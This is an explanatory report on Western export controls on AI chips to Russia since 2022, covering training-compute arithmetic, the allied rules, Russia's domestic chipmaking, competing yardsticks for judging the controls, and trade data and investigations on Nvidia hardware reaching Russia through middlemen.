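# Do sanctions on computing hardware limit Russia's AI capability?

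## What was banned, and why AI needs it

Since February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other governments have responded to the war in Ukraine by barring the sale to Russia of most modern computer chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. These measures are export controls, which are rules that forbid the supply of named goods or technology to a country, a buyer or a use, or allow it only under licence. The US agency that runs export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, named defence, aerospace and shipping as the main targets in *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022). The ban also affects Russian AI, which runs on the same chips. Observers disagree about whether it has limited what Russia can do with AI. Some point to the chips that still arrive through middlemen, others to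 how hard it is to buy them in quantity.

### The hardware behind an AI model

Suppose a bank wants a chat assistant that can tell a customer why a card payment failed. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random, so the model's first output is gibberish. Engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that came next, and adjust every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. Developers do this long calculation, called the training run, once per model.

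Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in single arithmetic operations. For a training run, a common rule of thumb is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four more for the corrections. If the bank trains a modest model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text, the run takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

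The central processor of an ordinary computer is poorly suited to training because it works through varied tasks a few at a time. Training consists almost wholly of multiplications that can be done at the same time, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once. Engineers also call accelerators GPUs, because the design began as a graphics processing unit. Nvidia, an American company, makes the leading ones. Its A100, from 2020, has a rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a reasonable rate for a well-run job, one A100 would need 21 years to train the bank's model and a thousand would need eight days. The thousand would have to exchange results over very fast links throughout the run, so the same number scattered among offices across a country would be of little use.

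Running the trained model to answer customers is called inference. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 300-token reply requires some 4 trillion operations, well under a second of arithmetic for one A100. But every reply needs its own computation, so the bank needs more accelerators as its audience grows.

The bank could also skip the training run by starting with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 2 billion tokens of the bank's own call transcripts would take a thousandth of the original compute, or about a day on a single server with eight A100s. A shortage of accelerators therefore hurts a bank that trains from scratch far more than one that fine-tunes an existing model.

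### The US rule of February 2022

The American controls took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) requires a licence to send Russia any item in categories 3 to 9 of the US control list. The Bureau's policy is to refuse these applications, except in a few cases such as flight safety and humanitarian need. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers, so the rule covers accelerators and the servers that hold them, as well as much less advanced goods that had not needed a licence before.

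Entry 3A991 of the list covers any microprocessor with a clock frequency above 25 MHz. Intel was selling 25 MHz desktop processors in 1989. The entry also covers any microprocessor that performs 5 billion operations a second or more with an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. *Critical-industry goods and critical-industry technology*, a schedule of British sanctions law, has the same entry under the same number. These thresholds are low enough to cover every AI accelerator on the market, whether or not the drafters had AI in mind.

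Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban covering only exports from the United States would not have stopped sellers from shipping them directly to Russia. The foreign direct product rule is meant to close that route. It brings a foreign-made item under US law on two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that the item is going to Russia or into something made there. An accelerator easily meets the first condition because engineers design it with American software and the factory makes it with machines that use American technology. Epifanova's *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (2023), a study for the German Council on Foreign Relations, notes that hardly any high-end chip is made without US software or tools, and that Washington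 had never before applied such a rule to a whole country.

Because of the condition about knowledge, a factory does not break the rule if it sells to a distributor abroad with no reason to suspect a resale to Russia, but the distributor breaks it by shipping the goods there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule's extension to foreign-made goods to bring in 2,000 extra licence applications a year, against 350 under the basic requirement. It also wrote a stricter version for 49 listed military buyers. This version covers even products that are not on the control list, except food and medicine, and the bureau's policy is to refuse every application under it.

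### The allied bans

The US rule exempted 32 countries that had committed to imposing similar controls: the 27 members of the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea and Taiwan were not on that first list.

The EU's ban applied from 26 February. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that since 2014 the EU had banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) only to the Russian military. The new ban also covered civilian users, with narrow exceptions. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) also added a long annex of advanced technology, parts of which bear directly on AI. The annex bans computers faster than 0.0128 "weighted teraflops", a measure of high-precision arithmetic speed. A server with a single A100 exceeds that limit hundreds of times over. The annex also bans equipment that links computers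 at more than 80 megabytes a second, which every training cluster needs, and machines that can print patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres on a chip. That limit is roughly ninety times coarser than the 28-nanometre technology behind Russia's own processors of the time, so the annex also denies European equipment to any factory that might replace the imports.

The sanctions deliberately exempt some hardware. Private individuals may still receive personal computers and phones. According to the text reprinted by Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, the annex does not cover an unlisted product merely because it contains a listed chip.

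Japan's ban came into force on 18 March. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) notice *外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく輸出貿易管理令等の改正について* (2022) lists high-performance semiconductors and, separately, general-purpose semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment. A later METI notice with the same title (May 2022) added another class of advanced goods from 20 May, including, according to Epifanova, quantum computers. South Korea banned shipments of various semiconductors, computers, sensors and lasers, and by early 2023 its list had grown to 798 items.

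Taiwan matters most because TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker, is there. Taiwan began strict reviews of exports to Russia on 1 March 2022, introduced a list of controlled goods in categories 3 to 9 on 6 April, and extended the list to Belarus on 6 May, according to *工具機出口俄羅斯管制說明*, a briefing for machine-tool exporters by Taiwan's International Trade Administration (2024). The April list contained 57 items and took effect at once, as Wang reported in *Russian export controls tightened* for the Taipei Times. Many accounts date the ban to June 2022, including Urusov (2023) in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, but the government briefing lists no measure that month. The foreign press probably just began reporting the technical limits in June.

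Silicon UK's *Taiwan Bans Most Chip Exports To Russia, Belarus* reported Taiwan's thresholds as 25 MHz, 5 gigaflops (5 billion operations a second) and 144 pins, all of which were already in the US entry 3A991. The pin limit in the US text applies only to custom chips whose function or place in the finished equipment is unknown to the manufacturer, though summaries often present it as applying to every chip. The International Trade Administration stated in February 2024 that it had never issued a licence for a controlled item to Russia.

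### Penalties for third countries

A country's export ban does not stop traders in countries without one. The United States uses secondary sanctions against such traders, penalizing firms in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party, and it can also put them on its export blacklist, the Entity List. In September 2022, a rule in the Federal Register (2022) placed six entities under the harsh military version of the foreign direct product rule because they had kept supplying blacklisted Russian buyers or were under sanctions themselves. Epifanova counts more than 50 non-Russian names on the Entity List in connection with Russia's military by mid-2023. In December 2023, a US executive order extended the threat of secondary sanctions to foreign banks that handle significant payments for Russia's military industry.

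A case in the Taiwanese briefing shows why firms fear a listing, even without a court fine. In early 2023 the US government blacklisted a Taiwanese chip company for helping Russia's defence sector. Its suppliers and customers stopped trading with it to protect themselves, banks refused to handle its payments, and the company applied to give up its status as a public issuer of shares.

The allies have also narrowed their focus over time. METI's *ロシア向け輸出禁止措置と「Common High Priority Items」等の輸出における注意について* (2023) sets out a shared list of goods that exporters should watch most closely. By February 2024 the list had 50 items, with four types of electronic components, such as integrated circuits, in the top tier. Investigators compiled it from parts they found in Russian weapons in Ukraine, so it only partly overlaps with what a data centre needs.

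The 2022 sanctions were written with shipments in mind. Remote access, which means renting time on accelerators that stay abroad, involves no shipment to Russia.

### What Russia had in 2022

Russia's AI companies had built their large computers with Nvidia chips. Two companies owned five of the seven Russian machines in the November 2021 Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine and develops its own language models, owned three, including the fastest, Chervonenkis, which ranked 19th and used Nvidia A100 accelerators. Sberbank, a state-owned bank that leads the national AI effort, owned the other two, Christofari and Christofari Neo. There had been a warning about this kind of dependence in 2013, when, Epifanova notes, T-Platforms, a major Russian builder of supercomputers, came under sanctions on suspicion of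 breaking export rules.

T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, is a smaller private company that resembles the bank in the example above. It has published language models built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It estimates that this saves up to 90 per cent compared with training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The state sets the aims for all these companies. President Putin has said that Russia cannot allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima.

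Russia did have processors of its own design. The Moscow company MCST developed the Elbrus line on its own architecture, and Baikal Electronics developed the Baikal line on designs licensed from the British firm ARM. Both are lines of general-purpose processors, which a server needs alongside its accelerators. They could have replaced Intel and AMD processors in a Russian AI cluster, but not Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC made almost all the Elbrus and Baikal chips, mostly with 28-nanometre technology.

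Urusov writes that TSMC stopped deliveries almost immediately after the invasion. In its public statement, quoted in Evertiq's *Taiwan and TSMC joins sanctions against Russia*, the company promised only to comply with the new export rules. A US official said it had left the Russian market altogether, according to Wang's report. The order of events suggests that American law prompted the early halt. Taiwan was not among the exempt countries, so the foreign direct product rule covered TSMC's factories from 24 February, nearly six weeks before Taiwan published its own list.

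The two designers lost their manufacturer. Baikal also lost more than 300,000 finished or part-finished processors, which remained in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program. Baikal's new server chip, which needed TSMC's finer 16-nanometre process, never reached mass production. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, said the designs were Russian but conceded that "there are no manufacturing facilities in Russia capable of producing these processors".

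Chinese factories have declined the work, and even with a willing manufacturer, the switch would have been slow. Every chip factory has its own design rules, and Urusov judges that moving a design from TSMC to another plant is only slightly easier than developing a new chip. Britain also sanctioned Baikal in May 2022, which bars ARM from selling it anything further. Baikal's licences for its existing chips remain valid, but it can't get any for the next generation.

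Mikron, the oldest Russian chip company, makes chips in Russia for bank cards and identity documents. To Vima reports that Russian chipmakers aim to produce 28-nanometre chips in domestic factories by 2030. TSMC was already using that technology to make Elbrus chips before the war.

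## Deciding what would count as a meaningful constraint

No Russian factory can make AI accelerators, so Russian companies must get them abroad or do without. In late 2026 they seemed to be doing some of each. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) says the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that they had bought more than that amount of Nvidia products since the invasion. Ten days earlier, Reuters reported that Russia's supercomputers dated from before the war and were ageing fast, in an article translated into Russian by Charter97, a Belarusian news site.

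Judging whether the ban works requires first deciding what it should achieve. People who think it should keep every chip out can cite Yle's finding as proof that it failed, while those who want Russia to fall behind can cite Reuters as a sign that it is working. Both groups may have their facts right, and more reporting would not settle their disagreement about the ban's purpose.

The governments behind the ban did not choose a single standard for what counts as a meaningful constraint. On 24 February 2022, officials announced several aims for a package that also targeted banks and oligarchs, and their statements fit four different standards. Neither President Biden's speech nor the White House fact sheet mentioned AI.

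### Four yardsticks

The strictest standard is total denial, meaning that no banned accelerator reaches Russia by any route. Some officials talked this way. Thea Rozman Kendler, who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that Russia's access to cutting-edge American and allied technology "will halt". In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2022), Daleep Singh, the deputy adviser, promised to "shut down its access to cutting-edge technology". The controls have failed by this standard, since one confirmed shipment is enough to fail it. Nobody could prove that they had met it without inspecting every server room in Russia. But a dozen smuggled accelerators are too few to train a large model, so failing this standard is weak evidence about Russia's AI capability.

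The same officials also gave a much weaker target. The White House's *Joined by Allies and Partners, the United States Imposes Devastating Costs* (2022) predicted that the controls would "cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports". Controls that only just met that target would let almost half of those imports through. The target also covers lasers, sensors and marine technology as well as chips, so Russia could lose most of its high-tech imports and still get accelerators, or lose its accelerators and keep most of the rest.

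Distance from the frontier is the time between a capability's first appearance anywhere in the world and its appearance in Russia. If a foreign model first passed some test in March 2024 and a Russian model passed it in March 2026, the distance is two years. This measure suits two stated aims of the sanctions. In *Address by the US President on Russia's unprovoked and unjustified attack*, Biden (2022) promised to "impair their ability to compete in a high-tech 21st century economy". In the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and HR/VP Borrell condemn the barbaric attack* (2022), Ursula von der Leyen said the aim was to weaken Russia's economic base and "its capacity to modernise". The controls succeed if the distance grows by more than it would have without them, and otherwise fail.

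Estimates of the gap differ widely. In December 2025 the Higher School of Economics, a Russian state university, put the lag in generative AI at three to five years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Three months earlier, Russian industry leaders had put it at about six months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Russian companies have an interest in appearing close to the global leaders. The two groups may also have differed on which models count as Russian. If a Moscow company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, the resulting model benefits from training done in China, so an estimate that includes such models will show a much smaller gap than one limited to models trained from scratch in Russia.

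Rankings help only a little. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, reports that the best Russian model came 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models. That ranking at least measures the models themselves. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool placed Russia 28th of 36 countries, but it combines infrastructure with talent, investment and policy, so a country's rank could fall even if it lost no chips.

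A third way to judge the ban is by how much extra money and time Russian developers need to get the same result. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary imposes UK's most punishing sanctions* promised to constrain Russia's military-industrial and technological development "for years to come", and Singh spoke of costs that "build over time". The best evidence would be invoices, delivery dates and how long comparable projects take in Russia and elsewhere. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* reports that accelerators priced at $30,000 to $40,000 each cost even more in Russia because of the logistics of parallel imports (goods brought in without the maker's consent).

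How much a mark-up matters depends on the project. Suppose a company has $35 million to spend on accelerators and middlemen add 50 per cent to the usual price of $35,000 each. The company gets 667 accelerators instead of 1,000, and its training run takes 50 per cent longer. An eight-day run then takes twelve days, which hardly matters, but a six-month run takes nine months, during which foreign competitors may release several new models. Almost any ban adds some cost, so it is too easy to count the controls as a meaningful constraint unless the person judging them says in advance how much delay is enough.

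The last measure is whether Russia loses a particular use of computing hardware, such as guiding missiles or running a national chat assistant. Kendler spoke of "degrading its military capabilities", and Biden of a blow to Russia's ability to modernize its forces. Sanctions would be succeeding if Russia stopped making a weapon, or made a worse version, because it lacked a chip, while a working captured weapon full of recent Western parts would be a sign of failure. Any assessment has to specify the use, because a ban that stops one use may leave another unaffected.

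British officials also wanted the controls to change Russian policy, which none of these yardsticks covers. An impact assessment by the UK government (2022) listed "coercing Russia to change course" alongside constraining its capabilities. The controls could deprive Russian AI of hardware without changing Kremlin policy, or the Kremlin could change course for reasons unrelated to chips.

### Five tasks

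"AI capability" is as vague as "works", so the table separates five tasks and gives a rough size for each, using the rules of thumb from the previous section and the same A100 accelerator. The examples are illustrative, and none of the figures measures an actual Russian project.

| Task | Example | Compute | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A single very large run | 10²⁶ operations | About 93,000 for 100 days |
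| Training a mid-sized model | 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ operations | About 780 for 100 days |
| Fine-tuning that model | 2 billion tokens of new text | 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations | 32 for two and a half days |
| Serving a whole country | 30 million people, each getting ten 300-token replies a day | 1.3 × 10²² operations a day | About 4,700, all year round |
| Running a model inside a device | A drone camera, 30 images a second | 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second | None: a small module will do |

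The frontier run needs more than a hundred times the compute of the mid-sized one. It also needs its accelerators linked together, so a buyer who collects a few at a time from different traders gets nothing useful for that run until they have a very large number. The mid-sized run needs nearly 800 accelerators, or about a hundred servers, and fine-tuning needs four servers. A patient and well-funded buyer might assemble a hundred servers through middlemen.

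The computation needed to serve a country is easy to overlook because each reply takes so little. But the service in the example does as much arithmetic in 67 days as the model's whole training run. The estimate assumes that the accelerators reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed, since in this kind of work they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. A company might therefore be able to train a model but lack the hardware to offer it to everyone. However, the serving machines do not have to be in one place, because a few accelerators can hold a complete copy of the model. Small lots of smuggled hardware are therefore useful for serving in a way that they are not for a frontier training run.

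The drone in the last row needs about a thousandth of an A100's peak speed. This task depends on the supply of small embedded modules, one per drone, so a shortage of data-centre accelerators barely affects it.

The controls could keep Russia out of frontier training entirely while barely limiting its use of AI in drones. Anyone who calls them a success or a failure should say which task they mean and what standard they are using.

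### Porous or binding

The evidence that the controls leak is mostly about weapons. In *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Feldstein and Brauer (2024) found that Russia's imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 and then returned to pre-war levels. They argue that many weapons need only ordinary chips of the kind found in microwaves. Where such a chip would overheat, Russian engineers add heat sinks and insulation. The generator of the Orlan-10, a drone that finds targets for Russian strikes, uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and ventilation systems. Traders in third countries supply the parts through shell companies, and governments in places such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have little reason to stop a profitable trade.

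This is strong evidence against the controls if they are judged by whether Russia has lost a military use. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because a data centre cannot run on chips made for microwave ovens, and Feldstein and Brauer accept that the West has denied Russia advanced chips. The trading network is still relevant to AI, since a middleman who can ship microcontrollers can also try to ship a server.

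*The Kremlin*, published in 2026 by the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, argues that "sanctions bring self-reliance". As evidence, it lists what Russia has built: the language models GigaChat (from Sberbank) and YandexGPT, a chip called ALTAI, and a medical-imaging platform used in 74 regions. It concedes that Russia can't compete at the level of the United States or China, largely because of its digital isolation.

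The list shows that Russia has working AI products, but not that sanctions produced them. Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in 2019, and GigaChat and YandexGPT came out in 2023, when companies worldwide were rushing to release rivals to ChatGPT. Russia has also not become self-reliant in AI accelerators. CNews, a Russian technology outlet, reported that in October 2026 a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no domestic ones. Baikal's AI accelerators are due only around 2029 or 2030, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*.

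People who think the controls constrain Russia tend to talk about quantity. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who left in 2022, told the Wall Street Journal that Russia has too few accelerators "even for current needs". Analysts had pointed out that buyers can get chips through China or Central Asia, but in his view "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". An unnamed AI executive still in Moscow agreed that advanced chips come only through "hacks" such as intermediaries. Podorozhnyy knows of the current shortage only through contacts in the field, but the Moscow executive presumably has to deal with it.

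The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*, from the summer of 2026, takes the same side. It cites Russia's new AI law, which lets developers use foreign open-licence components in models that the state will certify as "national". A government confident in its own technology would have less need for that allowance. But the article relies on the Journal's estimate that imports of AI-related chips fell by 84 per cent, so the two pieces are not independent evidence on hardware. It also blames low research spending and the emigration of scientists, which importing more chips would not fix.

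The sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Podorozhnyy does not deny that chips get through, and Feldstein and Brauer do not claim that the best ones are easy to buy. They disagree about whether the routes that carry millions of cheap components can also carry thousands of accelerators, year after year. None of these works makes formal forecasts, but their arguments imply different ones.

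| Yardstick | If the controls are porous or prompt self-reliance | If the controls bind |
|---|---|---|
| Total denial | Accelerators keep arriving, and volumes recover as traders find new routes | Some arrive in small lots, far below demand |
| Distance from the frontier | The gap holds steady or narrows, and Russian chips start to replace imports | The gap widens as frontier runs grow and old machines age |
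| Extra cost and delay | Mark-ups shrink as middlemen compete | Mark-ups persist, and companies shrink or postpone large projects |
| Loss of a particular use | Weapons and public services carry on with ordinary or domestic parts | Uses that need many accelerators suffer, even if drones do not |

### Why 2021 is the wrong baseline

The effect of the controls is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them, other things being equal. Comparing Russia before and after February 2022 does not test these predictions well, because 2021 is a poor substitute for the counterfactual.

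Comparing Russia's purchases before and after the ban isn't enough to measure its effect, because purchases might have changed without it. Suppose Russia bought 1,000 accelerators in 2021 and 400 in 2025. Comparing the two years would put the loss from the ban at 600. But the loss is 4,600 if the worldwide AI boom would otherwise have led Russian companies to buy 5,000 in 2025, and zero if the war and lack of money would have cut their purchases to 400 anyway.

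Other conditions changed alongside the chip ban. On the day it began, the United States cut Sberbank off from its financial system. A bank that struggles to pay foreign suppliers will buy fewer accelerators, even from suppliers who are free to sell to it. A month later Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, predicted that AI would spread more slowly across the Russian economy "just because money's going to be tighter" (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*). Engineers were already leaving Russia in large numbers. By November 2026 Putin was also complaining about shortages of electricity and grid capacity, according to the Reuters article in Charter97.

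ChatGPT appeared nine months after the invasion and set off a global rush for accelerators that no Russian company had prepared for. Russian use of accelerators rented through the cloud rose by 507 per cent in the year to the first half of 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. That rise probably reflects the same surge in demand that other countries saw rather than an effect of the sanctions, and it doesn't show how much more Russian use would have grown with unrestricted supply.

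Russia was also behind before the ban. Vanian cites a Stanford count of fewer than 50 peer-reviewed Russian AI papers in 2019, against more than 2,000 American ones. That count must be narrow, since the same article reports that Russian and American researchers co-wrote 911 papers in 2021, but experts he interviewed agreed that Russia already lagged. The controls can explain only the part of the gap that opened after February 2022, and the war, emigration and loss of funding may also have contributed to that part.

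## Measuring how many AI chips reach Russia

Even the purchases Russia did make are hard to count. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and traders in banned chips have good reason to hide their sales. Estimates of leakage (controlled hardware that reaches Russia despite the controls) rely on Russian customs records, its trading partners' export data, seized or recovered goods, and sellers' accounts.

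### How investigators count

Suppose a trader in Malaysia sends a server with eight Nvidia accelerators to a company in Hong Kong, which sells it to an importer in St Petersburg.

The importer of a server files a customs declaration giving the product, its value and the names of the sender and buyer. This is the fullest record of the sale. Journalists and researchers now get these declarations through unofficial channels, but *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, warns that the records are incomplete after 2023. A server that enters through Kazakhstan or Belarus usually leaves no Russian customs declaration, because those countries share a customs union with Russia. An importer who knows that the records leak may also declare the server as something harmless, to keep the supplier off a sanctions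 list.

The Hong Kong company declares an export to Hong Kong's customs office. The United Nations collects these figures from most countries and publishes them by destination and six-digit product code. If the company names Kazakhstan as the destination, the server drops out of Russia's total. The product codes also make AI hardware hard to isolate. One code covers all "processors and controllers", from the part that runs a washing machine to the most advanced chips, while graphics cards usually count as computer parts and complete servers as computers. An analyst who adds up only the chip code misses the server, but including the other two codes also brings in laptops.

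When a server goes from Malaysia to Russia through Hong Kong, Malaysia reports an export to Hong Kong. Counting the growth in shipments to Hong Kong as leakage, and then adding Hong Kong's exports to Russia, counts that server twice. Risinger and colleagues don't try to separate legitimate trade from the rest, because Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates import far more of these goods from the West than Russia could absorb.

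Some countries publish no trade data useful for counting chips. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the Brussels think tank still updates, uses data from 38 countries that accounted for 80 per cent of Russia's trade. Risinger and colleagues use more countries and cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russian imports. But that is a share of all imports, including food and cars, and chips may take different routes. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, and the institute had earlier traced about 5 per cent of Russia's 2023 imports of war-critical goods to it.

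Seized goods and the Nvidia parts that Ukrainian investigators recover from drones and missiles are the strongest evidence that particular shipments existed, but they are a poor guide to totals. Finnish Customs has opened more than 800 investigations into sanctions offences, about 90 of them for suspected aggravated offences. One concerned about €700,000 of electronics that a company had bought from online stores. Finland finds many cases partly because it looks for them, and a country that never inspects goods bound for Russia will find none, however much passes through.

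Russian companies offer and test Nvidia AI chips released after the invasion of Ukraine. The cloud company Selectel lists the H100 and H200 among the chips its customers can rent. The server maker YADRO has tested machines with up to four H200s, according to the Russian technology news site www1.ru (2026). Both cases show that the chips reach Russia, but not how many, because a company can advertise a chip or test a server with only a handful of them.

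### What the trade statistics show

In the article that To Vima reprinted, The Wall Street Journal used the UN figures to estimate an 84 per cent fall from the period before the war to 2024. The Journal also found that the share of these AI-related chips from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 per cent in 2021 to 92 per cent in 2024.

China and Hong Kong came to dominate recorded sales because sales from everywhere else almost stopped. If the pre-war total is set at 100, the 2024 total is 16. Recorded sales from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, from 22 to about 15, while those from everywhere else fell from 78 to little more than 1. These figures suggest that Chinese suppliers did not replace Western ones.

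The result depends heavily on how honestly those two places report. Risinger and colleagues compared UN figures with individual customs records and found that exporters report meaningfully less than Russia receives. China and Hong Kong appear to be two of the main sources of the gap. If both had reported only half of what they shipped, the 2024 total would be about 31 and the fall 69 per cent. For there to have been no fall, they must have shipped almost seven times what they reported. Underreporting on that scale is hard to believe, so the Journal is probably right that the total fell, even if its exact figure is wrong.

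The pre-war figure may also be a little high, which would slightly exaggerate the drop. Dutch exports to Russia of the integrated circuits that the allies watch most closely averaged about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million that December, apparently because Russian buyers were stockpiling.

Price changes also distort the count. UN figures always include a value but often omit the number of items, so the Journal's percentage probably refers to money. CNews reported in July 2026 that the Russian server market had grown by 30 per cent in a year, to 180 billion roubles, because memory and storage had become much more expensive. The number of servers delivered had not changed. Accelerators also cost more in 2024 than in 2021, so the number of chips probably fell by more than their value did.

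The Kyiv tracker is broader and more recent, and covers the 50 types of goods on the allies' shared list. Its second edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half and had not recovered. China now supplies about three quarters of the total, but Hong Kong became the main source of processors and other integrated circuits, which suggests that Russia is still buying Western chips by a longer route. The first edition reports that Hong Kong's monthly sales of the most sensitive chips hardly match what Dutch suppliers alone used to send.

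This conflicts with Feldstein and Brauer's finding that imports of transistors and microprocessors had returned to pre-war levels. They wrote in 2024, when fuller Russian customs records for the preceding years were still available, and the Kyiv researchers admit that their own method undercounts. The third edition, KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), addresses this by checking export statistics against individual import transactions, and it finds that the official statistics may understate the true volume.

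The tracker shows that in 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for the listed goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. Russia probably gets more than a quarter as many chips for its money as those customers do, because the list also includes bearings and machine tools, and the premium is smallest for the two tiers that cover chips and communications equipment. The premium across all suppliers, measured against world prices, has been below 50 per cent for most of the war. Some of the premium may also come from Russian buyers choosing more expensive models within the same product code.

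### Yle's trace and the middlemen

Yle reached its total of more than €100 million by searching customs data for Nvidia's products, which avoids the problem of vague product codes. Nvidia itself had not shipped the goods to Russia. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, converts the sum to dollars and calls the goods GPUs. Nvidia also sells gaming cards, network equipment and small embedded modules, so only part of the money can have been spent on data-centre accelerators. If all of it had been spent on accelerators at $35,000 each, Russia would have received about 3,100 in nearly five years.

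According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 300 companies from countries including the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China supplied the goods, and most appear in the records only once. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026) adds that the US or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of these suppliers, about a quarter. Most of the goods were already under sanctions when they left for Russia.

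The average supplier therefore sold about $360,000 of Nvidia products, roughly the price in Russia of one server with eight accelerators. This fits a trade in small lots, although a few suppliers may be large and regular. The one-off sales suggest that traders set up or borrow a company for one deal and stop using it before any government can sanction it. Incomplete records would produce the same pattern, though, because a company that made five sales would seem to have made only one if four of the declarations were missing.

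Three Finnish companies are examples of these companies. Luminor, registered near Helsinki, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions. Finnlife appears in the documents as the logistics intermediary for a cargo of Nvidia computer equipment that went to Mayak from Turkey. Its owner says that the company broke no rules and that EU customs authorities cleared every shipment. The third company, in North Karelia, had worked in wooden art and tourism and had never exported anything before the war. The Helsinki Times reported that Finnish Customs suspects it of supplying €2.7 million of chips, processors and connectors to Russia in 2022 and 2023. It allegedly bought parts from the US, the EU and China and sent them through companies in the EU and Hong Kong.

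An importer who depends on such companies must keep finding new ones, and whole routes can close quickly. Risinger and colleagues report that India's monthly exports to Russia of one group of goods, mainly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras, rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about the trade. Neither the export figures nor the warning was specific to accelerators, but accelerator buyers also need banks.

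The accelerator trade had a similar shock in late 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus reported that shell companies had been sending H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When a scandal broke over Nvidia's dealings in Asia, the Chinese middlemen ran short of chips and tried to order from an independent American company, which refused for fear of prosecution.

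### What sellers report

The Russian AI company Kodik reports the steepest fall. It says that parallel imports of servers with GPUs fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery times grew from two months to six (CNews, *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов*, 2026). Kodik has a commercial interest in this market, since customers who expect a shortage are more likely to sign with a firm that already has what they need. "Thousands" and "tens" are too vague for a precise count, but even the smallest drop they allow, from 2,000 servers to 99, is a fall of 95 per cent.

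Kodik's figure for 2024 is hard to reconcile with Yle's. If 2,000 servers held eight accelerators each, Russia imported 16,000 accelerators that year, worth $560 million at $35,000 apiece. That is five times the value of all the Nvidia goods Yle found since the invasion. The customs records may omit most of the trade, or many of Kodik's servers may have held one or two cheaper graphics cards, which would bring the figures much closer together. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

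There is also a competing figure for 2026. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) examined the Russian-language Telegram channel of Runli Tech, a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan. On 12 October the company advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300, a much newer accelerator than the H100. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could be sent to Russia through Hong Kong. With eight accelerators per server, the lot would contain 640. Even at $40,000 each, these would cost almost $26 million, about a quarter of Yle's total. Selling this lot to a Russian buyer could equal everything Kodik counted for the year.

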